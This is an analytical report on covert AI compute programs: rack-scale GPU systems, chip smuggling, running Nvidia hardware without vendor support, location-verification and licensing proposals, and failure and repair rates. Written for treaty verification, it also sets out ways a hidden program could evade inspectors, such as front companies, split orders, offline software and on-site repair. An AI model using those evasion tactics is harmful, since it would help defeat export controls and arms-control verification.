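Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that all communicate over NVLink. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 similarly connects 384 Ascend 910Cs to one another across 16 racks.

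| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 |
| Host processors | 36 | 192 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 |
| 16-bit speed (thousand trillion FLOP per second) | 180 | 300 |
| 8-bit speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | 360 | About 580 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 13.4 TB | 49 TB |
| Power | 125–135 kW | About 560 kW |
| Switch chips in the inner layer | 18 | 448 |
| Optical transceivers in the inner layer | None | 5,376 |

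The 16-bit speeds and Huawei's power draw are from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Nvidia's memory and power figures follow from the parts list in Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, and Nvidia's switch count is from *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024).

Huawei's paper gives the other component counts. Each of the 48 servers contains eight accelerators, four host processors and seven switch chips, and four further racks hold another 112 switch chips. SemiAnalysis puts the total number of transceivers at 6,912, of which 1,536 serve the outer network according to BestHub. That leaves 5,376 for the inner layer. Huawei's description leads to the same number, since 48 servers with seven switch chips and 16 links per chip make 5,376 links. (Each link needs a transceiver at both ends, so the counts agree if one transceiver can serve two links.)

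According to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), NVLink signals deteriorate over more than about one meter of copper. Nvidia therefore packed its 72 GPUs into one rack with about 5,000 short copper cables, and that much power in so small a space requires liquid cooling. Huawei used optical fiber, which let it spread the heat over 16 racks averaging 35 kilowatts each.

Nvidia had tried optics first. According to SemiAnalysis, it announced a system in 2022 that linked 256 H100s with transceivers, but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept those drawbacks because its chips were about a third as fast as Nvidia's and, SemiAnalysis argues, China has ample electricity and a strong networking industry.

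The links seem to work well. Huawei reports that bandwidth between chips in different servers is less than 3% lower than within a server. When running DeepSeek-R1, each Ascend produced 1,943 tokens per second, compared with 1,850 for each of DeepSeek's H800s, although the H800 is about a third faster in 8-bit arithmetic. The comparison favors Huawei because DeepSeek's figure is an average over real traffic, while Huawei's is from a controlled test. The comparison also covers only running a finished model, not training one.

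### What networking can replace

A hidden program that wanted 10,000 H100e could get them from 56 NVL72 racks or 34 CloudMatrix systems:

| | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 56 | 544 |
| Accelerators | 4,032 | 13,056 |
| Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | 32,000 | 104,000 |
| Power, before the building's own cooling | 7 MW | 19 MW |
| Transceivers, including the outer network | 16,000–24,000 | 235,000 |

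(The NVL72 transceiver range assumes four to six per GPU, depending on how many tiers of switches the outer network needs.)

So networking can make up for weak chips, but it takes more than twice the power, which can itself reveal a site, and at least ten times as many transceivers. It also doesn't ease the shortage of memory, the part China lacks most. CloudMatrix needs about three times as many memory stacks for the same computing power, though Huawei's stacks are smaller and older. A program short of memory would gain little from better switches.

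### The 2026 successors

Both companies now sell faster systems. Nvidia's is the Vera Rubin NVL72, and Huawei's is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Techzine describes the full Atlas 950 as 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, but Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024 chips, so the table uses that size.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 1,024 |
| Compute cabinets | 1 | 16 |
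| 16-bit speed (thousand trillion FLOP per second) | 288 | About 500 |
| 8-bit speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | 1,260 | About 940 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 20.7 TB | 98 TB |
| Power | 190–230 kW | About 1,600 kW |
| Weight | 1.8 tonnes | 27 tonnes |

The speeds and memory are from NVIDIA and Huawei, and the power and weight of Nvidia's rack from Hashrate Index.

CloudMatrix was 60% faster than the NVL72 of its time in 8-bit arithmetic. The 1,024-chip Atlas 950 is 25% slower than a single Vera Rubin rack and uses at least seven times the power, though the Atlas is still well ahead in 16-bit arithmetic and memory. Huawei has to link more and more chips to keep up because its new chip is slower than the 910C, while Nvidia's is much faster than its predecessor.

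Huawei's next system, due in 2027, will connect 4,096 Ascend 960 chips and have an 8-bit speed equal to about six Vera Rubin racks. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), 5,500 larger optical units will replace 40,000 separate transceivers and save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a CloudMatrix 384 uses.

Nvidia has also expanded its outer network. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists 144 network cards per rack, up from 72. Other American companies, including Google, Amazon and AMD, now build rack-scale systems too (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026).

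### Whether racks are harder to divert than servers

Weight alone is a poor obstacle to smuggling racks like Nvidia's NVL72. Jensen Huang has claimed that such racks are too big to smuggle, citing a weight of "nearly two tons", according to Fortune. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* describes smuggled units of eight B200s that were the size of a large suitcase and weighed close to 150 kilograms, or about 7.5 kilograms per H100e. An NVL72 weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar, which is also about 7.5 kilograms per H100e. A 10,000-H100e cluster of either type would weigh around 75 tonnes, a few truckloads.

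A more serious difficulty is that a rack is useful only as a whole. Traders can sell eight-GPU servers one at a time to buyers who plug them into ordinary data centers, but an NVL72 costs millions of dollars and needs liquid cooling and about 130 kilowatts of power in one place. If it arrives with a damaged switch tray or missing cables, the buyer may not be able to get replacements.

Known smuggling cases fit this explanation. Epoch AI lists B200s as about half of the chips in the Supermicro case and 80% of those missing from Megaspeed, but names no rack-scale system in its list of cases. The Keelung case involved eight-GPU B300 servers, which also dominate the Shenzhen market. In October, B300s also turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

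There is much less evidence of diverted racks. The GB300 rack pledged as collateral for a loan in Shanghai shows that at least one reached China. In *NVIDIA’s GB200 “AI Servers” Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China*, Zuhair claims a wider trade, but relies on the Financial Times investigation, which described eight-GPU units rather than racks. Three of the Chinese models with a Blackwell fingerprint match GB200 or GB300 chips, in quantities that would fill roughly 15 to 40 racks per model. Their developers may have rented the racks abroad, as INF Tech did with 32 racks in Indonesia.

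This evidence probably understates how many racks have entered China. Reporters find the servers because brokers advertise them to strangers, but a company that can afford 20 racks could buy them directly from a supplier without anyone advertising the sale.

Smuggled eight-GPU servers have also become very expensive. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖B300* puts the American price of a B300 server at about $550,000. In April 2026, sellers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan, 1.5 to 1.9 times the American price. By October 10 they wanted more than 17 million yuan, about 4.6 times the American price. In late November the highest offers reached $3.4 million, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

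At that price, the 500 or so servers needed for 10,000 H100e would cost $1.7 billion instead of about $275 million. Some of these offers surely come from people who have no server to sell. One broker told the Chinese magazine Caijing that he had spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a deal, and had once waited outside a hotel with 40 or 50 other middlemen, and no one there owned a server. Even so, the price rise suggests that smugglers can no longer meet demand as easily as they could when mark-ups were below 100%.

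Racks are becoming easier to use. Supermicro offers a cooling unit that needs no water supply from the building. Hashrate Index reports that a Vera Rubin rack takes about two hours to assemble, compared with two days for its predecessor. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn also plan to sell seven racks and their cooling in one container, which could be running on a prepared site in as little as 14 days instead of about six months. Anyone who diverted a container would get most of a small data center in one delivery, with about 4,500 H100e, though less than half as much in 16-bit arithmetic.

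That leaves the short list of customers as the main protection. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reports that by mid-November, Vera Rubin racks were operating at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and two smaller cloud companies. Nvidia could plausibly check every rack at five companies, but it already ships more than 1,000 a month, and some of the buyers are newer cloud companies, as was Megaspeed, which Nvidia had approved. The bank Nomura expects 60,000 NVL72 racks of all kinds in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). The 56 racks in the example above would be less than 0.1% of that.

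Smugglers can also keep avoiding racks, because Nvidia is continuing the eight-GPU format in its Rubin generation, according to a datasheet from its distributor PNY. DeepSeek-V3 shows that eight-GPU servers can train a leading model. Huawei also sells an air-cooled system of up to 96 chips that fits existing machine rooms, according to 陶.

### Purchases that could reveal a site

Brokers in China already look for hidden buyers in public records. One who spoke to Caijing searched customs and tax filings for trading companies that had suddenly paid large taxes and declared imports of technology products, reasoning that they had probably bought B300s. He never closed a deal, so his success rate is unknown, but inspectors would have better records and the power to demand answers.

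The most revealing purchases are of parts that few companies sell and few customers need, such as InfiniBand equipment. InfiniBand buyers mostly run AI clusters or scientific supercomputers, and Nvidia's records would show most first sales. A company that ordered several hundred InfiniBand switches but had no registered accelerators would need a good explanation. Buying cooling units for 100 kilowatts or more per rack is weaker evidence because many companies make them, though ordinary servers rarely need them. Purchases of host processors, drives and power supplies reveal almost nothing because every data center buys them.

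Buying the 16,000 to 24,000 transceivers for a cluster of NVL72s would look like an ordinary order from a cloud or telephone company. Buying the 235,000 for a CloudMatrix cluster would be conspicuous in most countries, but perhaps not in China. Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix-type systems. Those would contain about 7 million transceivers, so the hidden cluster would add only about 3% to that total.

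A program could also avoid InfiniBand, divide its orders among front companies, or buy years ahead. Each order might then raise no suspicion. To spot the pattern, inspectors would need delivery records showing that switches, transceivers and rack-sized cooling units were all going to the same address. Suppliers of uncontrolled parts currently have no duty to share those records.

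## Firmware and drivers without the manufacturer's cooperation

Nvidia hardware needs Nvidia's software to do useful work, but owners don't need the company's permission to run that software. Nobody has shown that any accelerator Nvidia has sold must contact the company before it starts work. A covert AI project with copies of the necessary software could therefore keep training models for years. It would immediately lose support from Nvidia's engineers and gradually fall behind owners who receive updates. Future chips may be different, because lawmakers and researchers want them to report their location or stop working when a licence expires.

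### The layers of software

Firmware is the lowest layer of software. The chip itself checks Nvidia's digital signature on the firmware, using a key built into its circuits at the factory, so it can start without an internet connection. But only Nvidia can issue altered firmware that the chip will accept.

Nvidia's driver is a free download. The company published part of its source code in 2022 and keeps the rest closed. In an eight-GPU server, the driver works with Fabric Manager, a program that sets up the NVLink switches each time the server starts. If Fabric Manager is missing or its version doesn't match the driver's, AI programs can't use the GPUs. Nvidia lists other programs for managing racks of NVLink switches.

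CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, runs on top of the driver. It includes libraries of fast routines for multiplying tables of numbers and exchanging results between chips. Most developers use these libraries through PyTorch, a free framework for building AI models. PyTorch's installer normally includes them, so a great many people already have copies.

The top layer is paid software. Nvidia has charged a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year, or $45 million a year for 10,000 GPUs, for AI Enterprise, a package of tested programs with technical support. Some of Nvidia's paid software, such as the program that divides one GPU among several virtual computers, checks for a licence. A large training run uses whole GPUs, so it doesn't need that program.

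| Layer | Where owners get it | Contact with Nvidia needed to run it? | If the owner never updates it | Can a capable team replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | On the hardware; updates from Nvidia or the server maker | No | Faults remain | No |
| Driver | Free download | No | New software eventually needs a later version | Only in part |
| Link management | Free download for servers; Nvidia or the server maker for racks | No | It keeps working with the old driver | With great difficulty |
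| CUDA libraries | Free download | No | New kinds of model may run slowly | Mostly |
| Enterprise software | Subscription | For some licences | Support and tested versions end | Yes, and training doesn't require it |

### What a program loses, and when

A program without Nvidia's cooperation immediately loses access to Nvidia's engineers and online services. Nvidia's engineers won't investigate its crashes or give it fixes before their public release. It also can't use Nvidia's servers to verify that a chip is genuine, though training doesn't depend on that. The program's own engineers can still look for faulty chips, because Nvidia's low-level diagnostic tool runs locally, according to TechSpot.

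Help from the manufacturer's staff can be valuable. In its records, Nvidia attributed DeepSeek's success with its R1 model to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Nvidia may have overstated its contribution, and nobody has published how much slower DeepSeek would have been without its help.

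Old drivers remain usable for years. Nvidia designs each major version of CUDA so that programs built with any release of that version can run on the driver that came with the first release. A driver from December 2022 can run most software built for CUDA 12, whose last major update came out in 2025. Paying customers eventually lose updates too. In 2025, Nvidia ended support for the V100, an accelerator launched in 2017, in new versions of CUDA.

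A program that misses updates can still lose a lot of speed, especially when its chips are new and their software is immature. In SemiAnalysis' tests, software improvements raised the utilisation of a group of H100s from 34% to 54% during 2024. A program that had frozen its software at the start of that year would have needed about 60% more chips to finish the same work in the same time. Later software updates for the same chip probably add less.

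Unfixed security holes matter less to a hidden program than to a cloud company. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's software that could let one customer of a shared server take over the whole machine. A program that keeps its cluster offline and trusts everyone who uses it faces little risk from such a flaw. A firmware fault is more serious because engineers can't correct the firmware, though they can avoid an operation that makes the chips crash.

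A strong team can write its own replacements for much of the remaining software, as DeepSeek did with software it later published. Nvidia publishes the source code of its library for exchanging results between chips, so a team can fix that library without the company's help. Nvidia's free files are the same for every user, and it can't know which of its many legal customers might pass on a new version.

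Chinese developers who use Huawei's Ascend chips avoid the problem, because the manufacturer is in the same country and wants them to succeed. But a cooperative manufacturer doesn't guarantee that the software is good enough, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips showed.

### Whether diverted chips work

Nvidia says it gives diverted systems no service or support, but that doesn't make them useless.

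The best evidence that AI chips can work without the manufacturer's support is DeepSeek's use of Nvidia Blackwells, which an American official said were in Inner Mongolia. If the official was right, a Chinese company has trained leading models on chips that Nvidia could not lawfully have supported. If DeepSeek rented them abroad instead, the data center's operator could have asked Nvidia for help with any failures.

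Buyers and lenders also behave as if diverted servers work. In October 2026, after at least three years of smuggling, sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than four times the American price for B300 servers. A lender in Shanghai accepted a smuggled rack as collateral, which it would be unlikely to do if the rack could not run. This evidence doesn't show how well the machines perform, and no owner of a large diverted cluster has published the cluster's utilisation or the time lost to crashes.

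Working without the manufacturer's support would be harder for people in a program hidden from treaty inspectors than it is for Chinese engineers. Chinese engineers can describe a crash on a public forum, hire a contractor or ask a friend at another company, while members of a secret program would have to solve the problem among themselves or disguise the question.

### Russia after 2022

Many suppliers withdrew from Russia at about the same time. Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022 and closed its Russian office that October. Intel suspended its Russian business in April 2022 and later blocked driver downloads from the country. By January 2023 it had restored the downloads, saying they were part of its warranty obligations.

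In March 2024 Microsoft began suspending Russian companies' access to many of its cloud products because of European Union sanctions. A company that depended on Microsoft's servers could lose its tools in a day, while one with software on its own machines could keep using the last version it had.

No one seems to have publicly measured how Nvidia's departure affected Russian AI clusters. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had built two supercomputers with Nvidia chips before the invasion of Ukraine. It released a language model called GigaChat in April 2023 and probably trained it on those machines. If so, they kept working for at least a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia. This is weak evidence about a modern cluster of 10,000 chips, which is much more complicated to run.

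### The dispute over remote control

The Chinese government suspected that Nvidia, or the American government through Nvidia, could secretly access or control the company's chips as well as withdraw support for them. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 that would allow this. The American Bazaar links the summons to calls in the United States for chips that can verify their location.

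The suspicion had some basis in American politics. Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Representative Bill Foster, who later became one of its sponsors, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. But he was proposing new rules, and the regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 already had such a feature.

Nvidia denied the allegation and repeated in December 2025, when it announced new monitoring software, that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. A company can't prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden function. Still, Chinese companies owned well over a million H20s, and Chinese security agencies had strong reasons to take some apart and publicise any back door they found. Nvidia would also risk its business worldwide if a customer discovered that it had lied. The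 denial is therefore believable, though it covers only the chips that Nvidia had made by then.

A kill switch would also work poorly against a hidden cluster, because a cluster without an outside connection would never receive the shutdown command.

### Checking where chips are

Nvidia's monitoring software can show roughly where a chip is if the owner cooperates. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated the feature as an optional update. The feature measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers of cable from the server.

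The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program also collects measurements of the firmware, which the chip signs with its own certificate. Nvidia's servers compare these measurements with the expected values and return a pass or a fail, according to the company's technical introduction. The program can read data but can't change any settings. The signed check doesn't work on Hopper chips, so it can't be used on smuggled H100s.

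On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc (2026) describes this in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* as part of a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

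Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to show treaty inspectors whether a chip is in its registered data center or a hidden one across town.

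A smuggler's customer has no reason to install the software, so it will not show where a smuggled chip went, but it can show that a chip may be missing from its original site. If Megaspeed had been required to run it on every GPU, Nvidia could have noticed within days that some had stopped reporting, instead of sending people to count them. Inspectors would then have had to find out whether those GPUs had broken, been switched off or left the building.

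### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of monitoring for exported AI chips, but as of December 5, 2026 it is not law. According to FDD Action (2026), Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, lead the House version, introduced in May 2025, and Republican senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that day. Bloomberg Government describes a voice vote, while Legis1 gives the result as 42–0. The summary of *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) says Congress approved the bill, but the body of the article describes only a step towards a vote of the full House.

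The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a different bill with a similar purpose, adds to the confusion. The full Senate passed it in May 2026, and it would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

The Chip Security Act is now likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate planned to include the act along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking machines. Beijing objected that month (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the package, according to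 Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

The Act may require less than its supporters suggest. The draft would accept facility inspections or company statements instead of location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These weaker options could still allow a scheme like the alleged Supermicro one. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to put the main requirements in place, according to Legis1, so if the president signed the bill at the end of December, the requirements could take effect as late as June 2027.

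Opponents say location signals are impractical or dangerous, though impracticality now looks like the weaker objection. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated checks based on signal delay with H100s.

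The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features would give attackers a new way into the chips. That risk depends on the design, since software that only reports a chip's status is less dangerous than a feature that lets a remote server shut the chip down.

### Chips that need a periodic licence

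A periodic licence would work even on a cluster with no outside connection, because a licensed chip stops unless permission arrives. A kill switch stops a chip only when it receives a command. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, of which three include periodic licences and four include kill switches.

In a typical design, the regulator issues a signed file that permits a particular chip to run for a fixed time or perform a fixed number of operations. The owner copies the file onto the server, so the chip never has to go online. The chip checks the signature and counts down its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working or runs very slowly until it gets another file. If a smuggler takes the chip from its registered owner, the regulator stops issuing files for it.

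Licences would have to be short to prevent a training run. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. If a program stole the chips just after their owner had installed 90-day licences, it could perform about three times that amount before the licences expired. Weekly licences would limit it to about a quarter of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a regulator that missed a week would shut down legitimate data centers. Few governments would want their hospitals or armies to depend on chips that a foreign regulator could disable by not renewing a licence, and the H20 dispute suggests that China would object.

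Licences would do little about chips that a hidden program already has. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed a version of licensing that manufacturers could add to some existing chips, including H100s, through a firmware update. But the owner has to install the update, and a hidden program would have no reason to. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar limit on location checks. These need newly made chips or an extra processor beside old ones, and probably better protection against tampering. They think one design for a secure extra processor could be ready for existing chips in under two years. Inspectors could fit it to chips in declared data centers, but not to chips they had not found.

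Chips made before the requirement, like a stockpile, would matter less each year if production kept growing. At the recent growth rate, they would provide about 15% of the world's compute after two years. If an agreement halted production instead, licences would apply only to the chips that inspectors had found and modified.

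## Failures and repair: Meta's training log and Shenzhen's repair shops

A hidden program would lose chips to breakdowns and could not send them back to Nvidia for replacement. Published records suggest that a well-run cluster would permanently lose perhaps 1 to 5% of its chips a year while they were fairly new. Repair shops in Shenzhen could save some of those. The training time lost after each failure may set the program back more than the dead chips do.

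### Meta's failure log

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, contains the most detailed public failure log of its time. It covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta put 148 of these interruptions down to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Scaled up to a year, the two together come to

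(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% of the chips

Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta counted interrupted jobs, not replaced cards, though people often repeat its figure as the rate at which GPUs die. The same chip can stop a run several times, and many faults clear after a restart. For example, an accelerator's memory has spare rows of cells, and the chip can switch to one when a row fails. The chip needs replacing only when it has used up the spares in one part of the memory.

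Counts of actual replacements are much lower. Zeoli gives figures for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, where technicians replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. The H100 rate is uncertain because it rests on only two replacements. Delta's chips were also lightly used. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that Delta's A100s were busy about half the time and its H100s only about a fifth of the time.

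The loss rate for chips that train models around the clock probably lies between Delta's and Meta's figures. It could exceed Meta's 9%, because a chip can also fail without stopping a run, for instance in a spare server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters. Those failures presumably include many parts besides GPUs, but many needed repair by the vendor, which a hidden program could not request.

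### Newer chips and newer clusters

Reliability at Meta improved after Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The equivalent for Llama 3 is 3.8. Faults in the GPUs' processors and memory would have affected about 3% of the chips a year, compared with 9% for Llama 3 by the same calculation. Some of that drop may be due to how faults were labelled, since a separate category called "PCIe device" also includes faulty GPUs. Counting the whole category would raise the 3% to 5%.

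Blackwell chips interrupt training more often. The table gives the average GPU-hours between interruptions so that clusters of different sizes can be compared.

| Cluster | Accelerators | GPU-hours between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 14,000 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 51,000 |
| Meta, Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 |
| Lablup | 480 B200s | 45,000 |
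| Meta, Muse Wonder | Blackwells | 47,000, later more than 54,000 |

(The third row assumes eight GPUs per server.)

The figure for OPT-175B, one of Meta's earlier models, is calculated from a count of restarts in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The Muse Wonder figures come from *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), which credits the later improvement partly to firmware fixes. Operators did not all define an interruption the same way, so small differences between rows mean little. But the pattern suggests that operators make each generation of chips more reliable as they learn to run it, then lose some of that progress when the next one arrives. A Blackwell does about 2.5 times as much work per hour as an H100, so it still completes more work between interruptions.

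A new generation of chips can fail very often in its first months. Meta's Blackwell cluster began with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would stop about every 12 minutes. Meta cut the number by 99% over the following year. ServerNews puts the later rate at 11 a day, about three times what Meta's own GPU-hours imply. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) also lists unreliability among the problems of GB200 racks, including downtime caused by the backplane, which connects the GPUs. A hidden program that got its Blackwells early would have had to handle these early failures without Nvidia's help.

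*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes individual Blackwell failures in more detail. Lablup, a South Korean software company, helped run a cluster of 504 B200s, with 480 for training and 24 as spares. In 55 days it recorded 13 GPU hardware failures, an annual rate of 17%. Thirteen failures are too few to show that B200s fail twice as often as H100s. Ten of the failures, on seven servers, produced error codes. For each code, Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Lablup also describes one GPU that the cluster's operators replaced after the server stopped recognising it. If that was the only replacement, the replacement rate was 1.3% a year.

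### What normally follows a failure

At Google, a monitoring system takes a faulty machine offline and runs many hours of stress tests on it. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair process that follows. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, so software first suggests which one is at fault. A technician unplugs that part and plugs it back in, which is often enough, or replaces it. The machine then goes through more tests. If several attempts fail, expert technicians take over.

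During repairs, the training run restarts from its last saved copy on a spare server. LLM360, an open-source research project, kept four spare servers for the 60 that trained its K2 model, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 servers. Meta runs 64 of every 72 Blackwells in its racks and holds the other eight in reserve.

A dead GPU normally goes back to the manufacturer. The warranty usually lasts three years, and Nvidia usually replaces a defective chip rather than repairing it. A hidden program can't get these replacements, so its stock of spares shrinks with every chip it can't fix.

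The rest of the procedure needs no help from Nvidia. Google's engineers took one or two months per type of machine to describe about 400 symptoms of failure for their diagnostic software. A hidden program could spare that much time, but it would have far fewer faults to learn from than Google, which can compare them across more than 50 clusters.

### The repair trade in Shenzhen

In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China repairing Nvidia accelerators that the United States had banned from sale there. The Reuters story *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), carried by BNN Bloomberg, draws partly on interviews with two of the firms in Shenzhen. Both mainly repaired H100s and A100s. The trade is legal in China, but neither firm wanted Reuters to print its name.

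| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier business | Repairing gaming GPUs for 15 years | Renting out GPUs |
| Began repairing AI chips | Late 2024 | 2025 |
| AI chips repaired per month | Up to 500 | Up to 200 |
| Price per repair | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) | About 10% of the GPU's original price |

The second firm would charge about $2,500 to repair an H100 that originally cost $25,000, so the two prices are consistent. Both are a small fraction of the cost of a replacement from smugglers.

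The first firm's advertising shows a test room with space for 256 servers, where it simulates a customer's data center to test repaired chips under load. If filled with eight-GPU servers, the room would hold 2,048 GPUs, as many as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Reuters does not say how many servers the room contains.

The shops test software, repair fans, replace broken parts, and diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and memory. They did not tell Reuters what share of their repairs succeed or which faults they cannot fix, but the H100's design suggests some limits. A gaming card's memory chips are soldered separately to the circuit board, so a workshop can replace one. An H100's HBM is sealed into the same package as the die, with connections far too fine for a soldering station. If a memory stack is dead or the die is cracked, the shop probably has to transplant a complete package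 from another broken board or abandon the repair.

The two firms' combined capacity of 8,400 repairs a year gives some indication of how many chips are in use in China without a warranty. If 9% of chips needed a repair each year, it would take about 93,000 chips to fill that capacity. That fits the large smuggling estimates, though customers would have bought some of their A100s legally before October 2022.

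People in the industry told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That would mean 20 to 50% of chips need repair each year, far more than in any of the records above. Repairers see only the chips that break, and many of those had run around the clock for years, perhaps in poorly cooled rooms. Still, second-hand and smuggled chips may be less reliable than Meta's, because Meta buys new chips and sets bad ones aside.

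A program hiding from treaty inspectors could not use these shops as freely as Chinese companies do, because a repairer sees serial numbers and can count the chips each customer sends. Hiring a few experienced repairers to work on site would be safer.

### Stripping some machines to keep others running

When no replacement parts are available, an owner can repair one broken machine with working parts from another. This is called cannibalisation, and armies and airlines have long done it. It suits AI servers because one bad part can put seven or eight good GPUs out of use.

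Suppose a program has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. Each year 9% of the working chips develop a fault that a restart won't clear, which is pessimistic, and the program manages to repair half of those. The annual loss rate is then 4.5%:

10,000 × 0.955³ ≈ 8,710 chips after three years

With no repairs at all, the program would have 10,000 × 0.91³ ≈ 7,540.

Training software usually needs complete groups of eight, however, and failures do not politely confine themselves to a few servers. If they strike at random, the chance that all eight GPUs in a server still work after three years is 0.871⁸, or 33%. So most servers would have at least one dead chip. The program can avoid this waste by moving good GPUs from damaged servers into the empty places in others:

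| After three years | Working chips | Complete servers without stripping | Complete servers with stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of failures repaired | 8,710 | 414 | 1,088 |
| No repairs | 7,540 | 130 | 942 |

Stripping servers for parts matters more than repair here. A program that repaired nothing but moved its GPUs between servers would have more than twice as many complete servers as one that repaired half its chips and left the rest in place. In the best case, the first program could also take network cards, power supplies and the baseboards that only Nvidia makes from 162 stripped servers.

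The repairs themselves would be cheap. About 2,580 chips would fail over the three years, or 72 a month. Attempting to fix all of them would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million at the first Shenzhen firm's prices and use about a seventh of that firm's capacity.

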